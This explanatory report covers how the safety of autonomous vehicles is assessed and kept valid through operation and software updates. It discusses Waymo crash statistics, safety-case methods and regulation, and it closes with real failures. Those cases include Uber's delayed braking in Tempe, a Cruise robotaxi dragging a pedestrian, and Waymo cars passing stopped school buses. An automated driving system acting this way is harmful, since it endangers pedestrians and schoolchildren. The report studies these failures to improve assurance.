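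Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim that the rate is below p. When no failures occur, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. Setting the resulting confidence to 95% gives

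n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p to RAND's death rate for human drivers and ε to a goal 100 times lower. The table compares the miles required. Its last column applies their theorem to the case of a single death and uses their assumption that no vehicle can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles.

| Method | Million miles with no deaths | Million miles with one death |
|---|---|---|
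| RAND's approach, no prior evidence | 275 | 435 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% sure beforehand | 69 | about 1,600 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% sure beforehand | 476 | about 2,000 |

A strong prior cuts the requirement by three quarters as long as nobody dies. One death then increases it more than twentyfold, because the worst prior is now one in which a vehicle that meets its goal almost never kills anyone. Under that prior, the death is strong evidence that this vehicle has not met its goal.

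The formula's result also depends heavily on the prior. At θ = 0.5 it requires 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's approach. At θ = 0.95 it requires none, since the assessor was already 95% sure. The safety argument therefore relies less on miles driven and more on the justification for θ. A simple, verified monitor is a good reason for a high value, but shared causes of failure, such as low sun in the only camera, are a reason to doubt it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from these vehicles.

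More recent work applies the method in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company begins with a small deployment and makes claims only about a limited period ahead. Safe operation in that period supports a larger deployment. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses evidence from one season to reduce the driving needed to support a claim about the next season in the same city. The town could use confidence bootstrapping by running two shuttles for a winter before buying ten.

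### Waymo's crash rates

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, enough to compare them directly with human drivers on outcomes more common than deaths. Waymo compares their crash rates with a human benchmark that it builds from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people do not report to the police.

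| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The table's counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. Waymo shows its own intervals as charts, so the table's intervals are calculated from the counts alone and treat the benchmark as exact. They reflect only chance, not errors in how Waymo constructed the benchmark.

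Earlier releases also reported fewer crashes. A peer-reviewed study published in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo says the study found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it also found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Each release includes the miles from the one before, so the three are not independent confirmations.

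Results for single cities need more caution. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 such crashes over the first 5.4 million miles there, as Waymo notes, and about 1.9 over the 8.6 million miles driven by June. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of recording none over those 8.6 million miles.

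Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to support one. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that Waymo's death rate is lower than the human rate. The national rate also may not apply to city streets.

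### Is the comparison fair?

Dividing crashes by miles does not make two groups comparable. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a valid comparison also depends on how researchers construct the benchmark, and on geography, road type and operating conditions. It cites the RAVE checklist, a set of recommended practices for such studies. Waymo says its method follows the checklist, and its adjustment for location addresses much of the problem. However, Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages, and it concedes that no perfect comparison exists.

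The correction for unreported crashes could make the reduction in injury crashes look larger than it is, because it relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The other objection concerns empty cars. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but a robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger does not. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that 52% of crashes in driverless operation involved a car without passengers. Among the more severe crashes, somebody was injured in 44% of those with an occupied driverless car and 14% of those with an empty one, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in severity to occupancy. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether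 or not anyone is inside. The second reply is persuasive because crashes with airbag deployment show the same 82% reduction as injury crashes. A rough calculation that applies Jang's proportions to Waymo's injury crashes, as if every car had been occupied, lowers the injury reduction to about 72%. Also dropping the correction for unreported crashes lowers it to about 59%. The benefit would still be large, but 82% is more precise than the evidence supports.

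Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. This is fair if the question is whether robotaxis reduce crashes today, but a city might reasonably ask how they compare with a careful driver in a new car. Insurance data allow part of that comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of latest-generation vehicles. Professional drivers would be another useful benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco,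 but it had only about one million driverless miles from Waymo.

Another concern is that Waymo designed the method and its researchers wrote the main studies. The company points to peer review and to its published data, which anyone can use to repeat the calculation. Repeating it would reveal arithmetic errors but not missing crashes. Federal rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and the regulator can investigate inconsistencies, so hiding many serious crashes would be difficult. A study from outside the company answers the concern better. Jang reports that Teoh and colleagues (2026), in a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that driverless Waymo vehicles were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but it also covers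 less serious crashes, so the two figures do not conflict.

Jang's own study needs no mileage data. It uses federal crash reports from all operators to test whether driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Between 2021 and 2024, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car was usually struck by the other vehicle. Waymo's results show a similar pattern, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. However, the mix of crash types cannot show whether crashes are rarer overall. Another limitation is that operators write the crash descriptions, which Jang classified with a language model. In 26 crashes where the recorded damage showed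 that the automated vehicle had struck the other, the model's classification matched the damage record only 7 times. Jang therefore used the damage records for the rear-end result.

Together, the studies strongly suggest that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do on the same streets. This conclusion does not extend to other companies, since Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes even in Jang's data. The results also average over many software versions, so they are weaker evidence about the latest release. Waymo uses its safety case, not these results, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

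### Certifying a failure rate by sampling

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes settling part of the question before deployment. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability δ and a domain ε of variations that the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then sample the system's behaviour and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. If the bound were no higher than δ, the system would receive a certificate, which would lapse if the system or its domain changed materially.

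The sampling method starts with images that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies of each. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. It fits a normal curve to each image's scores and uses the curve to estimate the probability of an error. It averages these probabilities over the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

In the emergency braking example, δ is 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, but Levy and Perl compare it directly with a sampling estimate of the probability that one altered image causes a misclassification. At ten images a second, an error probability of 10⁻⁹ per image could mean 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ errors per hour. Not every error would cause a crash, since the next image may correct it, but a certificate needs an argument that connects the two rates. A more serious problem is that the procedure starts only with correctly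 classified images. If the network misses 1 pedestrian in 100 in ordinary daylight, the procedure discards those cases.

The margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality. To keep the margin t below 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence (α = 0.01), it requires

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²) = 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ samples.

The zero-failure bound for the same target requires

n ≥ ln(1/α) / δ = 4.6 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 5 × 10⁹ samples,

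provided that none of them fails. At 1,000 images a second, the second test would take 53 days and the first about 73 million years. The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for results as variable as coin tosses, whereas the zero-failure bound uses the fact that failures this rare hardly vary at all. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not carry out the calculation for their own example.

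Using the zero-failure bound instead would require drawing a fresh image for each trial and counting actual errors rather than averaging fitted curves. The result would then no longer depend on the normal curve, which has to be accurate six standard deviations from its centre to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹. In one check against exact results, the fitted method estimated 94.44% where the true value was 94.61%. That gap is small enough for most purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

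Levy and Perl call the braking example a proof of concept and report no measurements from a real system. Their first stage is more useful than their second because it requires someone to publicly state the acceptable failure rate before the test. The town could adopt the first stage now with a more modest target, such as missing fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians. To show with 99% confidence that the shuttle's detector meets that target, the town would need about 46,000 independent, labelled examples from its own streets, with no misses.

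## How is a safety case kept valid through operation and updates?

The 46,000 examples would support a claim about one version of the shuttle's detector. If the manufacturer retrains that detector, or a workshop fits a different make of tyre, someone has to work out which parts of the safety case still hold. Loba and colleagues insist that an automated vehicle's safety argument should never be invalid after deployment. Current practice makes that difficult. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* cites a survey by Cârlan and Gallina, which found that engineers mostly maintain safety cases by hand and that the work is costly and error-prone. Engineers also tend to overestimate how much of the case a change affects, so they may redo work they could have kept.

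### From a measurement to a doubtful claim

A dynamic safety case links selected parts of the argument to live data and leaves the rest fixed. On the village shuttle, buckle sensors could check the assumption that passengers wear seat belts. No sensor can check the claim that competent people analysed the hazards, so that claim stays unchanged until someone reviews it.

The wet-road speed cap depends on the claim that every shuttle can brake at 3 m/s² on a wet road. Suppose the manufacturer made 98 test stops before release, and all of them reached that figure. Now each of ten shuttles makes one hard stop every night in a wetted lane at the depot.

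Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, express confidence in a claim as three numbers that add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

Each new batch of results adds to r and s, so good results raise belief slowly. If the batch includes failures, a second step moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in that batch. Suppose that on the second night three of the ten stops reach only 2.5 m/s². The disbelief for that night is 3/12, so this step moves a quarter of the belief to disbelief.

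| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the tests before release | 0.980 | 0 | 0.020 |
| After a night with ten good stops | 0.982 | 0 | 0.018 |
| After a night with three failures, before the penalty | 0.958 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| After the penalty | 0.719 | 0.265 | 0.017 |

If the operator has decided beforehand to treat the claim as doubtful when the figure is below 0.90, the claim is now doubtful, and it would take 22 nights without a failure to bring the figure back above that level. Counting alone, without the penalty, would have left it at 0.958, which is above the threshold. Herd and colleagues chose the penalty because they value a prompt response more than an exact probability, so the 0.719 is better read as an alarm level than as a 72% chance that the claim is true.

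Software could respond at once by lowering the wet-road cap from 14 to 12.9 m/s, the highest speed from which a shuttle that brakes at 2.5 m/s² can stop within 40 metres. In the morning an engineer might find that the three shuttles have tyres from a new supplier. Herd and colleagues expect safety managers to follow such trends and add restrictions or supervision, and engineers to use them to decide when to collect data or retrain. They also expect auditors to prefer periodic summaries. They suggest that some triggers should act only when a drop in confidence persists, to keep the system from switching back and forth.

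The method was tested on a traffic-cone detector in simulated roadworks. The simulator supplied the true number of cones, which a vehicle on a real road would not know. In tests the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7%, and the method turns this into a starting belief of 0.956 that the claim about the detector's performance is true. This starting belief also needs care, because if the claim required a detection rate of 99%, the same counts would be strong evidence that it was false.

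### Who or what acts on the result?

*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes a descriptive connection between a running system and a model of it, in which changes in the system update the model, from a prescriptive connection, in which changes in the model alter the system.

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that builds the safety case as a computer model linked to the designs, spreadsheets and proofs that support it. It then converts selected claims into live ones, which software evaluates repeatedly. This software "shall not take control of the system in any form", but the vehicle can use the result to decide whether to stop. An error in the evaluation therefore cannot steer the vehicle, although it could still cause harm if the vehicle relied on the result and failed to stop.

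The demonstration concerned an underwater vehicle for maintenance work in an enclosed pond. Every 50 milliseconds, the software checked whether sensor readings of an obstacle's distance, depth and speed fell within preset ranges. This check can detect a broken sensor but not a wrong reading that falls within those ranges. The live data came from simulation because the vehicle was not ready for operational trials, although the evaluation elsewhere describes it as deployed in a realistic environment.

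Wei and colleagues also compared how long three engineers took to develop a power supply unit and its safety case. The engineer who worked by hand took 505 minutes, the one with general modelling tools took 262, and the one with the team's own tool took 87. The first figure excludes the live part of the case. Because only one engineer used each method, some of the difference may come from the engineers rather than the methods. Evaluating the team's largest real set of models, with 5,689 elements, took 4.1 seconds, so a check every 50 milliseconds can cover only a small part of such a case.

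*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a prescriptive method for software that changes its own settings. Before release, engineers prove what they can about the controller, for example that it cannot deadlock and can always reach a failsafe mode. They leave blanks in the safety case for evidence that depends on conditions in service. When conditions change, the controller measures them, checks possible settings against a mathematical model, adopts one, and fills the blanks with the results.

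In the first example, an underwater survey vehicle chooses its speed and sensors so that it takes at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres and its sensors use at most 120 joules. If it cannot find acceptable settings within two seconds, it stops. The second example is a currency-trading system, whose failsafe is to place no order. Both are proofs of concept. ENTRUST stores every version of the safety case for auditors, and a person can be required to endorse major changes. ENTRUST assumes that the requirements are correct, so it can provide evidence that the vehicle meets the two-second limit but not that the limit is short enough.

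*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes to connect design-time verification with monitoring in operation and later changes. Each claim has labels for the condition to monitor, the minimum confidence (0.95, for instance) and the effort needed to reproduce its evidence. If monitoring detects a violation, the software reopens the claim. After an update or a persistent alert, engineers classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, then plan new evidence according to the effort required and the importance to safety. Tools can rerun proofs that take little effort, while people handle the highest-stakes claims.

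The team has built only the design-time part and illustrates it with a nuclear inspection robot that slows down at one radiation level and halts at a higher one. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a tool checks them again and rewrites the argument. This prevents copying errors, but it does not ensure that a formula expresses the claim beside it. For example, the paper describes one property as guaranteeing that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. The formula requires only that the robot be in that mode at some point while radiation is at the warning level, so a robot that ignored the next ten warnings could still satisfy it.

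### Practical drift

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* examines whether operation has moved away from the level of risk that an authority approved. It focuses mainly on practical drift, a gradual loss of safety margin through small trade-offs between safety and performance. Each trade-off seems harmless because no accident follows. The paper compares this drift to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit.

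In the paper's example, an aircraft uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway while taxiing. If the network loses the line, a protective function should disengage the network. To clear the runway sooner, the operator allows a larger deviation before disengagement. In the next ten taxi operations, the function fails four times by the original standard. According to the paper, the operator must keep counting failures against the original standard, because the relaxed one would leave some of them out of the records.

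The calculated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations, which is 1.49 times the baseline but still in the same risk category. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the chance rises to about 24 per 100,000, which exceeds the approved level. That rate averages one such accident in about 4,200 operations, so a long period without any would be unsurprising.

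These numbers are illustrative, and the first warning is weak because the disengagement function had already failed 8 times out of 32 in the tests before release. With a constant failure rate of 25%, it would fail at least four times in 22% of ten-operation periods, even if nobody had relaxed anything. The example's indicator, which allows two failures in ten, would raise an alarm in 47% of such periods. The method is more convincing when it adds up the effects of several relaxations, each of which might look acceptable to the person who approved it.

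### May good results relax a safety margin?

Some researchers want autonomous systems to trade safety margin for performance depending on the situation, instead of always allowing for the worst case. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* argues that such trade-offs can start practical drift and that a safety case should always account for the worst credible outcome. But it also calls for a way to determine which protections an operator may relax. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what evidence justifies relaxing a protection and when someone must examine that evidence.

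Designing for the worst case can limit performance. The village shuttle would have to pass every parked van at about 22 km/h to guarantee that it could stop for anyone who might step out from behind one. If a roadside camera showed that nobody was behind a van, the shuttle could safely pass it faster. Engineers can analyse the higher speed before release, including what happens if the camera fails, and the safety case can cover both speeds.

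Relaxing a margin because nothing has gone wrong is harder to justify. Sixty emergency stops without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to one in 20 stops (3/60). The record also comes from a shuttle with the old margin, which may be why none of the stops ended in a collision.

If live data may only tighten margins, false alarms will restrict the service permanently. With 20 indicators, the operator could expect two or three false alarms a year. If each lowered the speed limit by 1 km/h, the limit would fall by 10 to 15 km/h in five years. It seems better to let software tighten a limit immediately and restore the approved value once the shuttle passes a preset test. Loosening a limit beyond the approved value should require a new analysis and a person's approval.

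### Which evidence survives an update?

Suppose the manufacturer offers new perception software that detects pedestrians at 44 metres in daylight instead of 40, but takes 0.2 seconds longer. At 14 m/s on a wet road, the shuttle's stopping distance rises from just under 40 metres to 42.5, which is within the new daylight detection distance. If the detection distance at dusk is still 40 metres, the update has made the shuttle unsafe at dusk.

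Impact analysis identifies which parts of the safety case a change affects. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) suggests attaching an "input manifest" to each item of evidence, which lists the versions of everything used to produce it. A computer can then flag the item if any of those inputs now has a newer version. For the shuttle, the result might look like this:

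| Evidence | What the update changes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Wet-road braking tests | Nothing | Keep |
| Proof that the braking monitor keeps the shuttle safe | Reaction time, if the monitor uses the new software | Recalculate with 0.7 seconds |
| Pedestrian detection tests | The software tested | Repeat |
| Late detections in service | The software that made them | Keep as history and turn each one into a test |
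| Observations that passengers wear seat belts | Nothing in the manifest | Check again after release |

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) treats the problem formally. A forward pass finds the part of the argument that engineers can reuse. A backward pass checks whether the evidence still supports that part and carries any loss of support up to the main claim. The analysis assumes that claims that do not refer to a model of the system never lose support. This assumption is convenient but risky. The seat-belt claim, for example, is about passengers, but more of them may leave their belts undone if the new software gives a smoother ride.

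In regression testing, an average score can hide new faults. Suppose the old software missed 100 pedestrians in 10,000 recorded scenes and the new software misses 80. The new software is better overall, but 40 of those 80 might be people whom the old software detected. Engineers should therefore compare the two versions scene by scene and check whether the new misses share a condition, such as dusk. Recordings also cannot show how other road users would have reacted to the new software, such as how the driver behind would have responded if it had braked earlier.

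In a staged release, the new version might first run in shadow mode, processing live camera images without controlling the vehicle. It could then drive two shuttles before the rest of the fleet. A staged release catches large faults quickly but may miss smaller ones. Two shuttles that each drive 200 km a day cover 5,600 km in two weeks. If the new software tripled the rate of late detections from two to six per 100,000 km, there would still be a 71% chance of seeing none in those two weeks. If it raised the rate a hundredfold, to 200 per 100,000 km, the operator should expect about 11.

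Rollback returns the shuttles to the previous version. It works only if that version is still compatible with the current maps and sensors, and it brings back any faults that the update had fixed. The manufacturer should test the rollback before release, and decide how the shuttles will operate until they reach the depot.

### Miles driven by the previous version

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that claims about reliability in operation should name the version, the conditions of use and the changes that trigger a new assessment. Applied strictly, this would reset the shuttle's record at every update. Ten shuttles cover about 60,000 km a month. If the software changes monthly, a month without a collision supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below one per 20,000 km. Supporting a limit of one per 240,000 km would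 take a full year without a collision, and no version stays in use that long.

Counting all the distance the shuttle drove before its updates as evidence for the current version assumes that no update made the shuttle worse. If engineers are 95% sure of this for each of twelve updates, and their doubts are independent, they can be only 54% sure that it holds for all twelve.

A compromise is to use the old record to set expectations for the new version. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that Bayesian assessments can include the past behaviour of similar software. The weight given to the old record should depend on the impact analysis and regression tests. Nearly all the old evidence about braking should carry over if an update changes only the display that shows passengers the next stop, but much less should if it replaces the pedestrian detector.

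A service record also depends on the hardware and surroundings. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, consider products that have a service history and are to be used in a new environment or at a higher integrity level. They stress that only physical systems can fail, not software on its own. The shuttle's record therefore applies to the combination of software, computer and route, and a faster processor might require a new assessment even if the software is unchanged.

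Failures recorded with an earlier software version are easier to reuse than the miles driven with it. If version 1 missed a pedestrian at dusk, that situation is a useful test for version 2, however different the two programs are.

### Two regulated models of planned change

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates to road vehicles and entered into force in January 2021. The European Union made it compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles two years later. A manufacturer needs a software update management system, which an authority assesses and certifies for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive it, confirm that the update is compatible with their configuration, and find other systems that depend on the updated one. It must also record whether the update affects any system covered by type approval,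 the authority's approval of the vehicle's design. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority.

For over-the-air updates, the regulation also requires that the vehicle have enough power to finish the update and be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if the update fails or is interrupted. These requirements protect against a faulty installation, but not against software that installs correctly and then fails to detect pedestrians at dusk. The regulation does not require a staged release either, so the manufacturer has to find such a problem through its own tests and field data.

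The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. In December 2022, Congress explicitly empowered it to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Under FDA guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new submission, provided that it follows the plan and the results meet the stated criteria. Other significant changes still need the usual review.

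A similar plan for the shuttle might allow the manufacturer to retrain the pedestrian detector on local images, provided that the reaction time stays at 0.5 seconds and detection does not get worse for any group of pedestrians or in any lighting. The perception update in the example would fail the reaction time condition, so the regulator would have to examine it. The main weakness is that the manufacturer may reuse the same test images for every version. Over time the detector could get better on those images without becoming safer on the road, so the plan should also require new test images.

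Regulation 156 and an FDA plan complement each other. The regulation requires the manufacturer to follow a controlled process for every update, while the plan specifies the evidence that particular changes need. The plan is more useful for preserving a safety case because engineers have to state the acceptance criteria before they see the results. It works less well for urgent or unexpected changes because nobody could have described them in advance.

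### Use in industry

Industry already uses several parts of this approach. Aviation companies have long tracked safety indicators through their safety management systems, and process plant operators recalculate failure rates from field records. In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, AI software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart, along with its predetermined change control plan.

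Much less evidence supports safety cases that software revises from live data. The cone detector, the two underwater vehicles, the inspection robot and the taxiing aircraft were simulations, prototypes or worked examples, not products in commercial service. ENTRUST's trading example came from a European broker, but the self-adapting version was a prototype. Ul Muram and colleagues used simulators of Volvo construction machines. Their tool updated parts of the safety case by matching text, so it could easily miss a claim worded differently.

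This will be harder for larger systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists an overload of operational data, the computing needed to revise arguments automatically, and a lack of common standards among the obstacles. The shuttle's operator can start without solving these problems. It could record the version of every input to its evidence, link a few important claims to measurements such as the nightly braking test, and have an engineer approve each change to the argument.

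## What have failures in service revealed about design assumptions?

The shuttle's faults are invented, so its engineers can find the cause of each one. Four real failures on American roads between 2018 and 2026 are a harder test of the same methods. Two federal agencies documented much of what happened. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot impose rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, in which a manufacturer formally declares a safety defect and corrects it.

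### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At about 10 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's driving software and a safety driver on board. According to the NTSB's final report of 2019, the software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s). The car was then about 110 metres away and could have stopped in less than 30 metres.

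For most of that time, the software kept changing its classification of her, labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane. The design did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but then held back hard braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because of false alarms, to give the software time to confirm a hazard and the driver time to take over. By then, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in that situation the software was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If the software had braked at its limit of 7 m/s² as soon as it detected the danger, the impact speed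 would have been roughly 17 mph.

Such a delay is defensible only if the driver is watching the road. This driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Each car had a camera pointed at the driver, so Uber could have checked whether its drivers were watching the road, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. A few months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second employee from its cars, so it was relying on one person's attention.

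The car also had an independent monitor, Volvo's automatic emergency brake, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the brake active. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result, but even a much less effective brake would have helped.

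Uber acted only after the crash. It immediately stopped all road tests, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test eight days later. Tests resumed in Pittsburgh after nine months, with two employees in each car, a lower speed limit and real-time monitoring of the driver. By then Uber had also removed the braking delay, changed the software to keep an object's movement history when the object's label changed, and kept Volvo's automatic braking system switched on.

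### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after side impacts. The car drove about another 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

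The Cruise car had already reached a stable stop, but its fallback made it move again with a woman underneath. The design assumed that pulling over is safer than staying in the lane. This is usually true after a minor collision such as a scraped door, but moving the car is disastrous when someone is under it. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to analyse the collision, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them.

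A monitor could have prevented the second movement without recognising that a person was trapped. It would have needed only a latch, as in some Simplex designs, that keeps the car still after any contact near a pedestrian until a human has looked at the images. A car with this latch would occasionally block a lane.

Cruise learned of the dragging within hours. By the next morning it had a video of the whole event, and senior staff knew what it showed. That day they met officials from NHTSA and from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. They played the video but did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

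The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. On 7 November it recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision.

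The law firm blamed poor judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive anyone. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. Even at the higher rate, a fleet has only a 39% chance of such a collision over that distance, so analysts would have had to anticipate the problem. They could have done so by asking when the pull-over manoeuvre would be dangerous, as analysts using STPA do for every command.

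The software fault took five weeks to correct, but Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California. A regulator that has to rely on a company for the video and the incident report has little basis for approving a fix once it doubts that the company will disclose everything.

### Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

American drivers generally have to stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is out. Waymo's cars also have features that keep them from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how these features came into conflict with the stopping rule after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. When a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined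 that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

The features that prevent obstruction had been in the software before August and, by Waymo's account, had not caused this behaviour. They became dangerous when engineers changed a different part of the software, the kind of ripple effect that Kelly and McDermid describe. The design depended on the assumption that the software would never classify the car as obstructing a bus it had to wait for.

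On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded too early. Waymo's field monitoring detected the event, but the company only later identified it as the first known case. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus, near children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) states that a media report of the Atlanta incident prompted an investigation on 17 October, and judges it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

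In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in such events and found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it covered some 16 million miles in those 56 days. On 2 December, two weeks after the last car received the fix, Waymo decided to issue a recall.

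No restriction protected schoolchildren during those eight weeks. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that in November the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. On 24 November Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defect investigations, was still asking Waymo whether it had developed a fix.

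The violations continued after the November update, which had removed one reason for a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident with a different cause, in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

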